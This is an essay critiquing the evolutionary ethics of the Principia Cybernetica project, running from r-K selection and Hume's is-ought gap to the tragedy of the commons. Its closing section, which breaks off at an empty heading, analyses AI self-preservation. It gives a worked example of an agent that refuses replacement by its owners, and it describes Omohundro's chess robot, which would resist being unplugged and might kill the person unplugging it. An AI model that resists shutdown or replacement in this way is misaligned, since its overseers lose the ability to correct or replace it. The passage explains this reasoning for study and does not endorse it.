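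The theories also conflict in the opposite case, when the happier future is the shorter one. If ten billion people could either live contentedly for 10,000 years and then die out, or live in misery for 20,000, a utilitarian would choose the first future, although the second contains more survival. Someone who values happiness only as a sign of fitness would have no reason to choose the first future for its happiness, just as a driver gets no farther by making the fuel gauge read "full".

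### Developing one's abilities

The psychologist Abraham Maslow used the term self-actualisation for the full development of a person's abilities. He thought that people usually satisfy needs such as food and safety before turning to their highest possibilities. In *What is the meaning of life?*, Heylighen describes self-actualisation as the increase of fitness "in the mental domain". His reason, given in his 2000 review, is that knowledge, intelligence and wisdom may help people survive whatever the future brings.

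This is a good reason for a society to encourage many different abilities, since nobody knows in advance whether the next emergency will require a virologist, a diplomat or someone who can farm without machines. It is a weaker reason for each person to develop fully. A woman who spends thirty years becoming a great cellist has actualised her potential as much as anyone, but her playing is unlikely to save her life, and the hours of practice may have left her no time for children. A gifted climber may die climbing. People also have more abilities than they can develop, some of them harmful to others, and the possibility that any ability might one day be useful does not help them choose.

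### Long lives and small families

The editors' preference for long life over many children comes from the theory of r and K selection. The letters are from an equation for the growth of a population of size N:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

While the population size N is small, the population grows almost exponentially at the rate r. As N approaches K, the largest number the environment can support, growth slows to zero. In Principia Cybernetica's *r-K selection*, Heylighen explains that dangerous environments, which keep populations well below K, favour organisms such as mice that breed early and often. He compares their reproduction to a lottery in which the only way to improve one's chances is to buy more tickets. Safe but crowded environments favour organisms such as elephants, which have few young and care for them well.

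Heylighen mentions a test of his explanation of ageing. Opossums on an island without predators live much longer than mainland opossums, even when both live safely in zoos. The difference must therefore be inherited, which fits his explanation.

Heylighen and Turchin then apply the theory to people. They write that modern society increasingly resembles a K-environment, and that evolutionary theory therefore implies that people should value long life and extended development and suppress their inherited tendency to have many offspring.

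The theory is less secure than they suggest. Rethink Priorities' *Life history classification* reports that the theory lost importance in the early 1990s because many species do not match it. Marine turtles, for example, live long but have many young. Another criticism is that the theory combines an environment's danger and its resources in a single scale. This is a particular problem for Turchin, who expected the universe to have room for everyone once people were immortal. Immortal people would live in safety with abundant resources, which fits neither an r-environment nor a K-environment.

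Even where the theory holds, long life is a means of leaving surviving descendants. An elephant that raises six calves over a long life is fitter than one that lives just as long and raises none. The theory may support having fewer children and looking after them well, but not having too few to replace the parents. It supports an endless life only if that life leads to more descendants or if something other than genes is to survive.

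Heylighen and Turchin are also selective about what they take from K-environments. Heylighen writes in *r-K selection* that competition in these environments is strong, and that only the strongest, largest, most developed or most intelligent survive and reproduce. If people ought to value long life because their society resembles a K-environment, then by the same reasoning they ought to compete ruthlessly. The editors instead recommend cooperation, for reasons unrelated to r-K selection.

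### What the happiest countries have in common

The last step leads to a list of social values. Veenhoven's World Database of Happiness combines hundreds of surveys in which people rated their satisfaction with life. In Principia Cybernetica's *Societal Progress*, Heylighen and J. Bernheim report that average satisfaction is higher in countries where people have better health and more education, information, wealth, freedom, democracy, safety, and equality between classes and between the sexes. Heylighen adds in *Happiness* that equality has a somewhat weaker connection with satisfaction, and that wealth matters less once a country is rich.

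Few people would object to the list, but it is hard to tell from such comparisons how much each item contributes to happiness, because rich countries also tend to be healthy, educated and free. The data also connect the list with fitness only if happiness is connected with fitness, and the low birth rates of the happiest countries are a reason to doubt that. It would be more direct to compare countries by whatever the editors want to survive, such as populations or ideas. If the measure were population, some of the least free and least wealthy countries would rank above freer and richer ones.

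Heylighen and Bernheim point out that the list is remarkably similar to the values in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and *Evolutionary Values* takes this similarity to show that people can agree on universal values rationally. A simpler explanation is that the drafters of the Declaration and the people who answer surveys want many of the same things. The similarity also has an important limit, because the Declaration forbids arbitrary imprisonment however little it affects average satisfaction. If a government imprisoned 1 per cent of its people without trial, and each prisoner's satisfaction fell by 4 points on a ten-point scale while nobody else's changed, the national average would drop by 0.04 points, too little for an ordinary survey of a thousand people to detect.

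## Does evolution give a reason to value survival?

The editors derive long life, happiness and human rights from fitness, so a reader who sees no value in fitness has no reason yet to accept the derivations. The editors know that evolution itself doesn't provide this reason, because the fact that fit systems last and unfit ones disappear doesn't show that people ought to be fit. They try to make their case without that argument.

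### From "is" to "ought"

The classic complaint about such arguments comes from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume remarks that writers on morality begin by describing God or human affairs in sentences with "is" and "is not", then switch without warning to sentences that all contain "ought" or "ought not". Since "ought" expresses something new, he asks these writers to explain how they derived it from statements of a different kind. For example, "couples ought to have children" does not follow from "couples who have children pass on their genes" without a further premise, such as "people ought to pass on their genes", which already contains an "ought".

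Hume distrusted the word "natural" as well. If it means "not miraculous", vice is as natural as virtue. If it means "common", heroic virtue is as unnatural as extreme brutality, because both are rare. If it means "not artificial", no action is natural, because people act with a purpose.

*Evolution to Autonomy* defends evolutionary ethics against Hume. It argues that he modelled his philosophy on Newton's physics, which had no place for ends in nature, whereas biologists can recognise ends of a kind. It concludes that autonomy is the natural goal of human development, because human beings evolved towards flexibility and self-direction. But the "attractors" in this theory are only the directions in which a lineage is likely to change. These directions are also facts, so Hume's request for an explanation applies to them too.

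### What Moore meant by the naturalistic fallacy

G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), made a different point, about what "good" means. He thought goodness was a simple property, like yellow, which nobody can define by breaking it down into other properties. Whatever definition someone offers, people can still ask "with significance" whether the thing defined is good. If "good" meant "likely to survive", asking whether a very hardy parasite is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, but people can meaningfully ask it, and most would answer no.

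Moore used the name "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of identifying goodness with any other property, natural or not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he accused both the evolutionist Herbert Spencer and T. H. Green, who based ethics on metaphysics, of making this mistake.

On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Turchin use "naturalistic fallacy" for the belief that evolution determines people's values, or that people can deduce their values from it. This meaning is much closer to Hume's complaint than to Moore's. The usage is common. Teehan and diCarlo (2004), in *On the Naturalistic Fallacy*, also describe the fallacy as deriving values from facts. Felis, in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, calls this a mistaken use of Moore's term.

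A writer can avoid one of these mistakes and still make the other. Principia Cybernetica's *Eternal Philosophical Questions*, a page of short answers, suggests that people might "equate good or higher values with anything that contributes to survival". Someone who does this has not deduced a value from a fact. But if the equation is a claim about what goodness is, it is the mistake Moore warned against. If it is only a proposal about how to use the word "good", it is not a fallacy, and readers are free to decline it.

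A well-known weakness of Moore's argument is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Goodness might likewise turn out to be fitness. But chemists had evidence about water, and a defender of fitness would need comparable evidence. Hardy parasites and long-lived tyrannies are evidence against the claim, because they survive well without being good.

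Moore discusses Spencer in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of his book. He points out that the organisms natural selection favours need not be the fittest for any good purpose. If the Earth cooled, a species that people consider far lower than themselves might outlast them, and Darwin's theory would explain that result equally well.

Moore thought evolution had some relevance to ethics. More evolved things might be better, or being more evolved might at least be a reliable sign of being better, but to find out, people would first have to know what "better" is. He also allowed that studying evolution can help people see what they can achieve and how, but he complained that writers on evolution seldom limited its study to this "humble, ancillary" role. The project's main argument comes close to doing so.

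### The conditional argument

Having accepted that nobody can deduce values from nature, Heylighen and Turchin argue from a wish:

1. If people's goals are incompatible with the conditions necessary for survival, natural selection will eliminate those people.
2. They wish to avoid this.
3. They will therefore have to do everything to maximise survival.

This does not derive an "ought" from an "is", because the reader supplies the wish. "Have to" is used here as in "you have to leave by eight to catch the train", which applies only to people who want to catch the train. This fits Turchin's view that people choose their supreme goals freely.

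The trouble is that the conclusion is too strong. To avoid elimination, people need goals that are *compatible* with survival, and a great many goals are. Let P(g) be the probability that a community lasts another century if it pursues the goals g. At most, the argument supports a constraint:

choose any g for which P(g) ≥ c,

where c is the level of safety the community insists on. Heylighen and Turchin's conclusion calls for a maximum:

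choose the g for which P(g) is highest.

Suppose an island town can spend 10 per cent of its income on sea walls and have a 98 per cent chance of lasting the century, or spend 60 per cent and have a 99 per cent chance. If the townspeople insist on 95 per cent, either plan is enough, so they can choose the first and keep their orchestra and long summer holidays. If they have to maximise survival, they must give up most of what they enjoy for one percentage point, and then give up more for any further gain.

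The editors' best reply is the Red Queen principle. If people who merely get by always lose to people who keep improving, then only the best strategy allows survival in the long run, so satisfying the constraint requires reaching the maximum.

This would be right if competition left no slack, but it usually leaves some. Among animals, chance matters more than selection when differences in fitness are small enough. In a population of 10,000 breeding individuals, a variant that lowers fitness by one part in a million is almost as likely to spread as one that makes no difference. The islanders face flooding from the sea, which does not adapt to them. The reply has more force for armies and companies, whose rivals do adapt. But even a company only has to stay ahead of its rivals, which may take much less than everything it could do.

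The constraint also requires somebody to set c. It cannot be 100 per cent, because no plan is certain to work, and nothing in the theory of evolution favours 95 over 99.9. People who want to last must therefore also decide how much danger they will accept for the sake of other things. People do live this way, but that decision is a second value judgement, where the editors wanted a consequence of selection.

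### The "implicit value" of selection

*Evolutionary Values*, a Principia Cybernetica page signed by all three editors, argues more directly that natural selection "has an implicit value" because it involves a preference for some states of affairs over others. It therefore takes survival as the primary value. If selection really preferred survival, nature would already contain a value that people could simply discover.

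But "preference" is a figure of speech. A slowing river drops gravel before sand without preferring gravel on its bed. Heylighen could answer that a control system can have a goal without having a mind, but natural selection is not a control system, because it has no feedback loop that detects a species' decline and acts to reverse it.

Even a real goal would not settle what people should want. A tapeworm behaves in ways that keep it alive in its host, but this gives the host no reason to help it. McShea (2023) observes in *Evolutionary Success* that "success" is a value term, and that values imply a standard. Biologists may choose survival as their standard and call rats successful, but the fact that rats survive does not require that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* gives the example of male lions, which tend to kill unrelated cubs when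 they take over a pride, probably because lions that did so left more offspring. If men had inherited a similar tendency for similar reasons, this would be no argument for acting on it.

The editors also appeal to Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. They use this rule to find which combinations of goals make a stable system: if everyone murdered, murderers would run out of victims. Kant, however, asked whether a person could will the principle for everyone without contradiction, not whether the resulting society would last. If stability were the test, celibacy would be wrong, because universal celibacy would end humanity in little more than a century, yet a celibate monk does nothing wrong. Slave-owning societies would pass the test, because they lasted for many centuries.

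### People who accept the price

The conditional argument does not apply to people who do not wish to survive, or who want something else more. The project gives the example of suicide, and Heylighen and Turchin respond only with a warning that the world will soon forget the person.

This is hardly an objection for someone who wants to die. A friend would give different reasons to live: despair often passes, the person may later be glad to be alive, and other people love them. None of these reasons depends on natural selection or on some people being forgotten sooner than others. The argument therefore leaves out most of what makes survival worth wanting, even for people who want to live.

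Other people want to live but put something else first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Ethics* mentions Maximilian Kolbe, a Polish priest who gave his life in a concentration camp to save a fellow prisoner. Kolbe became famous, so the editors could say that his example survives as a meme. But a childless woman might see a minibus go into a river at night, pull out three strangers, go back for the driver and drown, without anyone ever finding out who she was.

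Heylighen and Turchin could truthfully have told her that her goals were incompatible with her survival, but she already knew that when she went back into the water. Their argument would not have given her a reason to stay on the bank, because she did not put survival first.

The editors could count the survivors instead, since she lost one life and saved three, but then their verdict depends on the tally. If she had died saving one stranger, older than herself and also childless, there would have been less survival overall, yet few people would think her action any worse. A better answer is that a society in which nobody looked after themselves would not last long enough to contain rescuers. This is true, and it gives a society good reason not to demand such sacrifices of everyone, but it doesn't give her a reason to refuse to make one.

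### Chosen or derived?

Several of the project's texts are hard to reconcile on this point. In *Will for immortality*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, the editors write that ultimate goals "cannot be derived, only chosen". But according to *Eternal Philosophical Questions*, the supreme goal "derives logically" from the cybernetic world view. This is Turchin's goal of contributing constructively to evolution, now with the purpose of maximising the long-term chances of survival.

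One could try to reconcile these statements by supposing that people choose survival and then work out that the way to get it is to make a constructive contribution. That would be reasonable, but it would make the contribution a means to survival rather than a supreme goal.

Survival works better as a constraint on goals than as a goal in itself. *Evolutionary Values* states that primary values cannot come from nature but "must be consistent with evolution". On his Principia Cybernetica page about the meaning of life, Heylighen calls fitness "merely a guideline" and says there are infinitely many ways to increase it. On this reading, the world view rules out some goals and people choose freely among the rest.

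This is probably the most defensible form of the project's ethics, but to adopt it the editors would have to drop the phrase "derives logically", the instruction to do everything for survival, and the ideal of constantly increasing fitness. What remains gives much less guidance, since a university town, a monastery and a fishing port can all be compatible with the survival of humanity. Even the "must" in "must be consistent" is only a prediction about who will last. The woman at the river did not contradict herself by choosing a goal that the constraint rules out.

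### Following evolution or fighting it

The debate is much older than the project. Spencer believed that evolution led towards peaceful societies whose members helped one another, and he often wrote as if conduct were better because it was more evolved. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, disagreed. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, thieves and murderers "follow nature just as much" as the philanthropist. Huxley thought that evolution may explain how good and evil tendencies arose, but that it gives no new reason to prefer the good ones. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, he said that society makes ethical progress by combating the cosmic process, and he later compared civilisation to a garden that survives only while a gardener holds back the wild plants.

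Like Huxley, the editors want moral codes to restrain the selfishness that selection among genes has favoured. Huxley saw this restraint as resistance to evolution, while the editors describe it as a new stage of evolution, in which memes undergo selection. Part of this dispute is verbal, since Huxley granted that human ethics is itself a product of the cosmic process. But they also disagree about standards. Huxley's gardener pulls up nettles because he prefers roses, even though nettles do better in that soil. The editors would need some reason to think that roses will last before favouring them.

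Fifty years after that lecture, Huxley's grandson Julian, also a biologist, defended the opposite view. He thought that evolution progressed towards greater control over the environment and a fuller realisation of life's possibilities, and that it was right to keep this development open. Moore had already answered this kind of argument by arguing that calling evolution progress is itself an ethical judgement, so it cannot be the source of ethical judgements.

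The embryologist C. H. Waddington offered a subtler defence, arguing that people's readiness to accept moral authority serves to let each generation pass on what it has learned. He concluded that we can judge an ethical system by how well it serves human evolution, much as we judge a diet by whether it produces healthy growth. The comparison is a good one, because doctors do not need anyone to deduce the value of health before they treat people. But doctors can rely on their patients wanting to be healthy, whereas someone who learns what moral rules are for still has to decide whether she wants that purpose served.

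The psychologist Donald Campbell, whom Heylighen and Turchin cite for their warning about the naturalistic fallacy, was more cautious. In 1975 he told the American Psychological Association that moral traditions had evolved to curb the selfishness that biological evolution had built into people, and that psychologists should not lightly dismiss them. A rule that has lasted for centuries may contain knowledge that nobody can put into words. The editors adopted this respect for inherited wisdom, but added that such wisdom concerns past situations. This is a sensible reason to hesitate before abandoning an old rule, provided that one shares the purposes the rule has served.

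In the 1980s the historian of science Robert Richards openly tried to bridge Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". He argued that evolution has shaped human beings to act for the good of their community, and that acting this way is what people mean by being moral, so they ought to do it. He compared this "ought" with the one in "lightning has struck, so thunder ought to follow". Critics pointed out that the "ought" about thunder expresses an expectation. If no thunder follows, people are surprised, but they don't think a moral duty has been broken.

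Richards argued more convincingly that every ethical theory eventually appeals to facts about what people accept on reflection, so an evolutionary theory is no worse off than the others. He may be right, but then people's considered judgements justify the theory, and explaining how people came to have them adds little. Richards's conclusion also favours the good of the community, which is not the same as its longest possible survival.

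Felis's argument is closer to the project's. He holds that whatever benefits an organism's fitness is, in effect, of intrinsic value to that organism, and that cultural selection extends what a person values to include every other human. The first claim is questionable. A man who has a vasectomy so that he can spend his life sailing has sharply reduced his biological fitness, but it is hard to see what he has lost if he never wanted children.

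### Street's challenge

Since 2006 much of the debate has concerned an argument by the philosopher Sharon Street. Nuccetelli notes in *Moral Knowledge* that newer evolutionary arguments like this one can be made without defining "good" in natural terms or inferring an "ought" from the course of evolution. Street starts from the claim that natural selection has thoroughly shaped what people value. Hunter-gatherers whose moral beliefs led them to leave more descendants passed on their dispositions, whether or not those beliefs were true. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the beliefs that selection favoured matched them. Street concludes that there are no such truths, and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it.

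The belief that survival is good is especially vulnerable to this argument. Creatures that didn't care about their own survival would have left few descendants even if survival were worthless. So the fact that nearly everyone thinks survival is good is only weak evidence that it is good independently of what anyone wants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. David Enoch suggests that survival might be good, in which case beliefs that promoted it would tend to be true. His critics object that he is relying on one of the beliefs in question. David Copp holds that moral truths concern what societies need to continue and cooperate, so minds that evolved in societies would tend to get them roughly right. Street answers that Copp finds this theory plausible because his own mind evolved.

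William FitzPatrick, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, rejects Street's starting point. People have discovered truths of topology and quantum physics that were of no use to their ancestors, and he thinks they may have discovered moral truths through the same general ability to reason. Some people have concluded that humanity should stop having children, a belief hard to explain as a product of selection for reproduction. Street's defenders can answer that mathematicians have proofs and physicists have experiments, while people who reason about ethics must eventually rely on moral intuitions, which Street distrusts.

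If FitzPatrick is right, people can consider on its merits whether survival is good, and may find it good only under certain conditions. Street's view fits better with that of the editors, who say that people choose their ultimate values rather than discover them. On her view, someone's wish to survive can make survival valuable for that person without any support from evolution. But the woman at the river wished to save the people in the minibus, and her wish could make their rescue valuable in the same way.

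## Whose survival counts: genes, persons, societies or life as a whole

A person who adopts survival as a value still has to decide what should survive. The project's editors give several answers. In *Evolutionary Values*, they recommend keeping "our genes (or memes)" in existence, call the continuation of evolution itself the ultimate good, and then refer to maximising humanity's fitness. Heylighen and Turchin's page on ethics adds the individual and the planet's ecology. In the Manifesto, Turchin and Joslyn ask everyone to "preserve the species and the ecosystem".

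These answers lead to different actions. Suppose a wealthy widow wants to leave her money to whatever best promotes survival. Where it should go depends on what she wants to survive:

| What is to survive | Where she might leave her money |
|---|---|
| Her genes | To her grandchildren, so that they can afford large families |
| Her memes | To a fund that prints and translates her books |
| Her own mind | To a company that promises to store it in a computer |
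| Her society | To her town, for a sea wall |
| The planet's ecology | To a nature reserve that is closed to people |
| The process of evolution | To a laboratory that sends hardy microbes to other planets |

Each of these bequests promotes survival, so the advice to maximise survival does not help her choose. She could divide the money, but then she would have to decide how much each kind of survival is worth.

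The phrase "genes (or memes)" joins two things whose survival can conflict. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, grew to several thousand members in nineteenth-century America by converting adults and taking in orphans, so their ideas spread while their celibacy limited the spread of their genes. The survival of a society can also differ from that of its members. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992, but its citizens lived on, and a monastery may last for a thousand years, far longer than any of its monks. If only evolution itself has to survive, the standard is the easiest to meet, since evolution would continue even if only bacteria were left.

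The editors value humanity's survival over that of genes, since they want a shared code of ethics to restrain the selfishness that genes produce. Humanity may well need such a code to survive, but this does not explain why its survival should matter more.

### What is best for the part and for the whole

Heylighen traces most of the problems of evolutionary ethics to suboptimisation, the attempt to get the best result for a whole system by getting the best result for each part separately. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The problem of suboptimization*, he explains that this fails because the parts interact, so the whole is not just their sum. A wolf does best by letting the others hunt and then eating a share of the meat, but if every wolf did this, the pack would starve. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Suboptimization* adds the stronger claim that improving one part may make the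 whole worse.

Heylighen's main example is the tragedy of the commons, which he takes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Suppose ten shepherds share a pasture, and each animal brings its owner a yearly profit of 100 − N, where N is the total number of animals. The group's profit is then

N(100 − N),

which is highest when N = 50. If each shepherd keeps five animals, each animal earns 50 and each shepherd earns 250.

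One shepherd now adds a sixth animal. With 51 animals on the pasture, each earns 49, so he earns 6 × 49 = 294, a gain of 44. The other nine shepherds earn 5 × 49 = 245 each, a loss of 5 each, or 45 together. The group loses only 1 overall, but every other shepherd has a similar reason to add animals. If they continue until nobody can gain by adding another, each may end up with nine. Each animal then earns 10 and each shepherd 90, little more than a third of the original 250. Heylighen writes that a shepherd's gain from another animal always exceeds his own loss from the thinner grass, so the group finally exhausts the pasture. In this example, the gain runs out before that happens.

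This conflict is fairly easy to resolve, because all ten shepherds are better off if they agree to keep five animals each and enforce the agreement. Now suppose that each household needs 300 a year to live and has no other income. The pasture yields at most 2,500, which is enough for eight households. If ten share it equally, each gets 250 and none has enough to live on. The village can survive only if two households give up their shares, so no agreement about grazing will make all ten better off. If those two have nowhere else to go, the village's survival conflicts with theirs.

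Heylighen later returned to the subject in *Ethics and Complexity*, written with Clément Vidal, a philosopher at his university. They consider suboptimisation the fundamental issue of ethics, and suggest defining the task of ethics as finding rules and controls that reconcile the values of the whole with those of its parts. A limit on grazing is such a rule, but it cannot help the two households. Their own example is a cell that does best by growing without restraint but then becomes a tumour that endangers the body. That choice is easier than the village's because nobody minds what happens to the cell, while the households mind very much what happens to them.

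### The main remaining problem

Heylighen and Turchin admit on Principia Cybernetica Web that the "main remaining problem" of an evolutionary ethics is how to reconcile survival and development at the levels of the individual, society and the planet. They call for a careful cybernetic analysis of how the levels affect one another. The villagers could learn from such an analysis how many animals the pasture will support and what will happen if they exceed that number, but not how much two households should suffer for the sake of the other eight. Even a complete analysis would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved.

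Donald Campbell and Heylighen explain in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Human society* why people are torn between these levels. Small groups combine into cities and cities into nations, and each time the interests of the smaller unit compete with those of the larger one. Sterile soldier ants do not compete to reproduce within their colony, but people who cooperate still compete with each other to reproduce, which has made them "profoundly ambivalent" social animals. Loyalty to a small group can also harm a larger one, as when colleagues cover up a mistake that their organisation needs to know about.

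Giving priority to the larger unit does not end the conflict. In *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson (2024) writes that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level and tends to be undermined by selection at lower levels. If so, a society that puts its own survival first must keep working against competition among its members. But Williams' Rule, named after the biologist George Williams, concerns what makes a group function well, and people can accept it without thinking that the group matters more than its members.

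Joining minds together might not remove the conflict. Heylighen and Turchin leave open whether an immortal mind would exist "most effectively" as one individual, a "metabeing", or as a society of individuals, a "superbeing". (The Manifesto does not make this distinction.) A metabeing would have no separate members to come into conflict with the whole, but someone who joined in order to live forever might no longer exist. In a superbeing the members would survive, but they would still have conflicts, for example over who should give up memory when it ran short. Heylighen and Turchin ask which form would be more effective, but people deciding whether to join would first want to know whether they would still exist afterwards.

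### "Human plankton"

In the Manifesto on Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin and Joslyn write that probably only a small part of humanity will integrate, because the will to immortality varies from person to person and integration "can only be free". They compare life to a growing pyramid, whose base widens as its top rises. Most living matter still consists of plankton and other simple organisms. They predict that the rest of humanity will continue to exist as "human plankton", unable to compete with the integrated part, which will ultimately control the universe.

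All three editors signed a milder version on Principia Cybernetica in 1993. They left out the sentences in which the rest live on as plankton and cannot compete, and changed the cosmos from a "battlefield" to an "arena for evolution". But they kept the prediction about who will control the universe, and the phrase "human plankton", which appears in a question about whether such people could crowd into rockets and travel for up to fifty generations to reach a star.

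The moral objection is that this ethics seems to make people's worth depend on their power. Turchin and Joslyn could reply that they only predict who will have power, as a historian might predict that an empire will crush its neighbours without approving. But in the same document they say that everyone should maximise the potential for further integration, and that whatever does not develop perishes. If fitness is the basic value and unintegrated people are less fit, it is hard to see what in this ethics would give them equal worth.

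Suppose the integrated part of humanity wants to flood a valley where 20,000 unintegrated people live. The duty to preserve the species does not protect them, because billions of other people would remain. If the valley contains no rare plants or animals, the duty to preserve the ecosystem may not protect them either. A defender of human rights would say the residents have a claim to their homes however little they contribute to evolution. The editors also approve of human rights, but they derive them from average happiness, which the misery of 20,000 people would hardly change.

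Plankton is also an odd symbol of failure for an ethics based on survival. It does roughly half of the photosynthesis on Earth, and single-celled life has outlasted every mass extinction. Judged by survival alone, it has done better than any large animal. Turchin and Joslyn can rank integrated beings above it only if they also value control or complexity for its own sake.

They call the conflict between integration and freedom the basic contradiction in humanity's development, and warn that suppressing creative freedom, as totalitarian states do, leads to an evolutionary dead end. They therefore insist that integration be voluntary and that the creative freedom of those who join remain "inviolable".

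Free entry means that nobody may force people to join, but it does not protect those who stay out. The freedom is also limited if outsiders cannot compete. A shopkeeper is free not to sell online, but if all his customers move there, he has to follow them or close. Turchin and Joslyn do not mention a right to leave, and such a right would be of little use to a member whose brain had already died.

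They support creative freedom by comparing people with cells. Cells continued to metabolise and divide after they joined to form bodies, and the life of the body depends on their doing so. They write that the corresponding function of a person is the creative act of free will. But a body strictly controls when its cells divide, and a mature human red blood cell cannot divide at all. Cells that divide freely form a tumour, as in Vidal and Heylighen's example. A super-being that treated creativity as a body treats cell division would let its members create only when it needed new ideas.

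The comparison with cells also troubled Heylighen, who acknowledges in *The Global Superorganism* that a society in which individuals are "little cells" recalls the states of Hitler and Stalin and the dystopias of Orwell and Huxley. But he argues that as global society becomes more integrated, individuals and organisations gain functional autonomy and hierarchies decline. This would be reassuring if the trend continued, but a freelance driver who takes no orders from a boss may still have no say in the rules of the system that sends him passengers.

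The computer scientist Jaron Lanier complains more broadly that what he calls "cybernetic eschatology" shares a doctrine of historical predestination with some of history's worst ideologies. He does not mention the project here, and Turchin denied that evolution has to follow a particular course. But the complaint does apply to the statement that integrated humanity "will ultimately control the Universe", which presents that outcome as certain.

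### Survival for how long?

Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, extends the project's ethics to cosmic time. He says that anyone who makes survival the highest value has to answer two questions: survival of what, and for how long? Answers to the first could range from oneself and one's family to the galaxy and the universe, and answers to the second from a human lifetime to the 13.7 billion years of cosmic history. Vidal's own answer is that the process of evolution should survive forever. He presents this as consistent with the project and quotes the editors in support.

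Vidal considers five kinds of immortality and finds the first four insufficient. There is no proof of an afterlife for the soul. Individuals who live on in bodies or computers will eventually run out of usable energy. Shakespeare's works have lasted for centuries, but people may have forgotten them in a million years. Life can continue through its descendants, but in about a billion years the Sun will boil the Earth's oceans. The fifth kind, cosmological immortality, would require intelligent beings to find a way around the death of the universe. He speculates that they might make new universes, each of which would have to produce beings capable of making more.

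With this longer horizon, Vidal comes close to reversing the project's view of individual immortality. Turchin and Joslyn thought human death was of no use to evolution. Vidal argues that immortal individuals would reduce variation and might prevent higher forms from developing, as would have happened if plants had blocked the evolution of animals. He asks whether individual immortality would be a "societal cancer", since cancer cells do not die when they should. In a healthy body, 50 to 70 billion cells die every day. He concludes that people have an evolutionary responsibility to be willing to die. He also sees an advantage in very long lives, because people who expected to be alive when the Sun swells up would have a personal reason to plan for it.

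Vidal treats the human species as expendable too. He borrows an image from the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz, who watched a grapevine put down new roots from its branches. Two decades later the original trunk had rotted away, but the vine was still growing. Humanity could be like the trunk, and its culture and technology could be like the branches. Even the universe might be expendable. If civilisations can make new universes, Vidal expects them to put much of their energy into that and little into maintaining "our disposable universe".

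The longer horizon therefore moves the conflict to a larger scale. Society may have to let individuals die, evolution may continue without the human species, and a chain of universes may continue without this one. Some conflicts disappear when people plan further ahead. A shepherd who thinks only of this year may ruin a pasture that he would protect if he planned for thirty. But other conflicts remain however far ahead people plan. If the other nine shepherds always kept five animals each, even an immortal shepherd would gain 44 every year by keeping a sixth.

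An infinite horizon can also make the conflict harsher. If a policy raised the chance that evolution continues forever from 10 to 10.001 per cent but killed half of the people now alive, someone who valued only infinite continuation would have to accept it. Vidal recommends nothing like this. He thinks that people can use evolutionary principles for good or bad purposes, and he adds what he calls developmental values, such as more cooperation and less violence. But these values would rule out the policy only if they mattered for their own sake, in which case the continuation of evolution would not be the only ultimate good.

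Vidal suggests that people can accept their own deaths by widening their sense of self. He writes that someone who identifies with all of life loses only a small part of herself when her body dies. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who compared a good life to a river that gradually widens until it merges with the sea. This view may well comfort a person who is going to die anyway, but it does not settle whose survival should come first, because it works only for people who already identify with the larger whole. A shepherd whose household has to give up its share of the pasture may find some comfort in her village's survival, but the eight households that stay cannot decide for her that this is enough.

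## Survival as a final goal and survival as a means

Turchin and his colleagues place survival at the top of the hierarchy of goals. They write on Principia Cybernetica Web that the human will to immortality extends the animal's will to live. Researchers who worry about dangerous artificial intelligence also expect capable machines to protect themselves, but they place survival lower in the hierarchy. They think a machine would try to keep running because it can achieve very little once it stops. Survival would then be an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues to reach another goal, rather than a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake.

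The difference matters once survival stops being useful. Suppose an agent has a goal worth 100 points and a probability of 0.9 of reaching it. Its owners want to replace it with a newer system that has the same goal and would reach it with probability 0.95. One agent cares only about the goal, and another also counts its own survival as worth 20 points:

| | Value of continuing | Value of replacement |
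|---|---|---|
| Survival only as a means | 90 | 95 |
| Survival also worth 20 in itself | 110 | 95 |

The first agent accepts replacement and the second refuses. More generally, if p is the agent's own chance of success, q is the chance that the goal will be reached without it, and s is the value it places on its own survival, then it gains

100(p − q) + s

by continuing. If nobody will take over the work, q is 0, and continuing gains the first agent 90 points and the second 110. Both then have a strong reason to resist, so resistance to shutdown does not by itself reveal whether an agent values survival as an end or as a means.

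### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave the instrumental argument its best-known early form. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the action with the highest expected value. If someone unplugs it, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent this. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

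The robot does not need to fear death or have any feelings about it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, said that it made no difference whether engineers built such a system from neural networks or theorem provers. He expected machines that improve themselves to pursue their goals more and more consistently, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles until the money ran out. But an agent has little reason to remove an inconsistency that seldom causes it any loss, so the pressure to become consistent may be weak.

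Omohundro called self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He recommended that designers counteract it by giving the chess robot other goals, such as not harming people. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) mentions an exception, a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but he considers such goals irrelevant to most real systems.

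If many copies of the chess robot are running, the loss of one matters less, but Omohundro thinks each would usually still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. Similarly, if the agent in the replacement example distrusts its owners' figures and puts the newer system's chance of success at 0.85, it compares 90 with 85 and refuses to be replaced, even though it places no value on its own survival.

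### Bostrom's two theses

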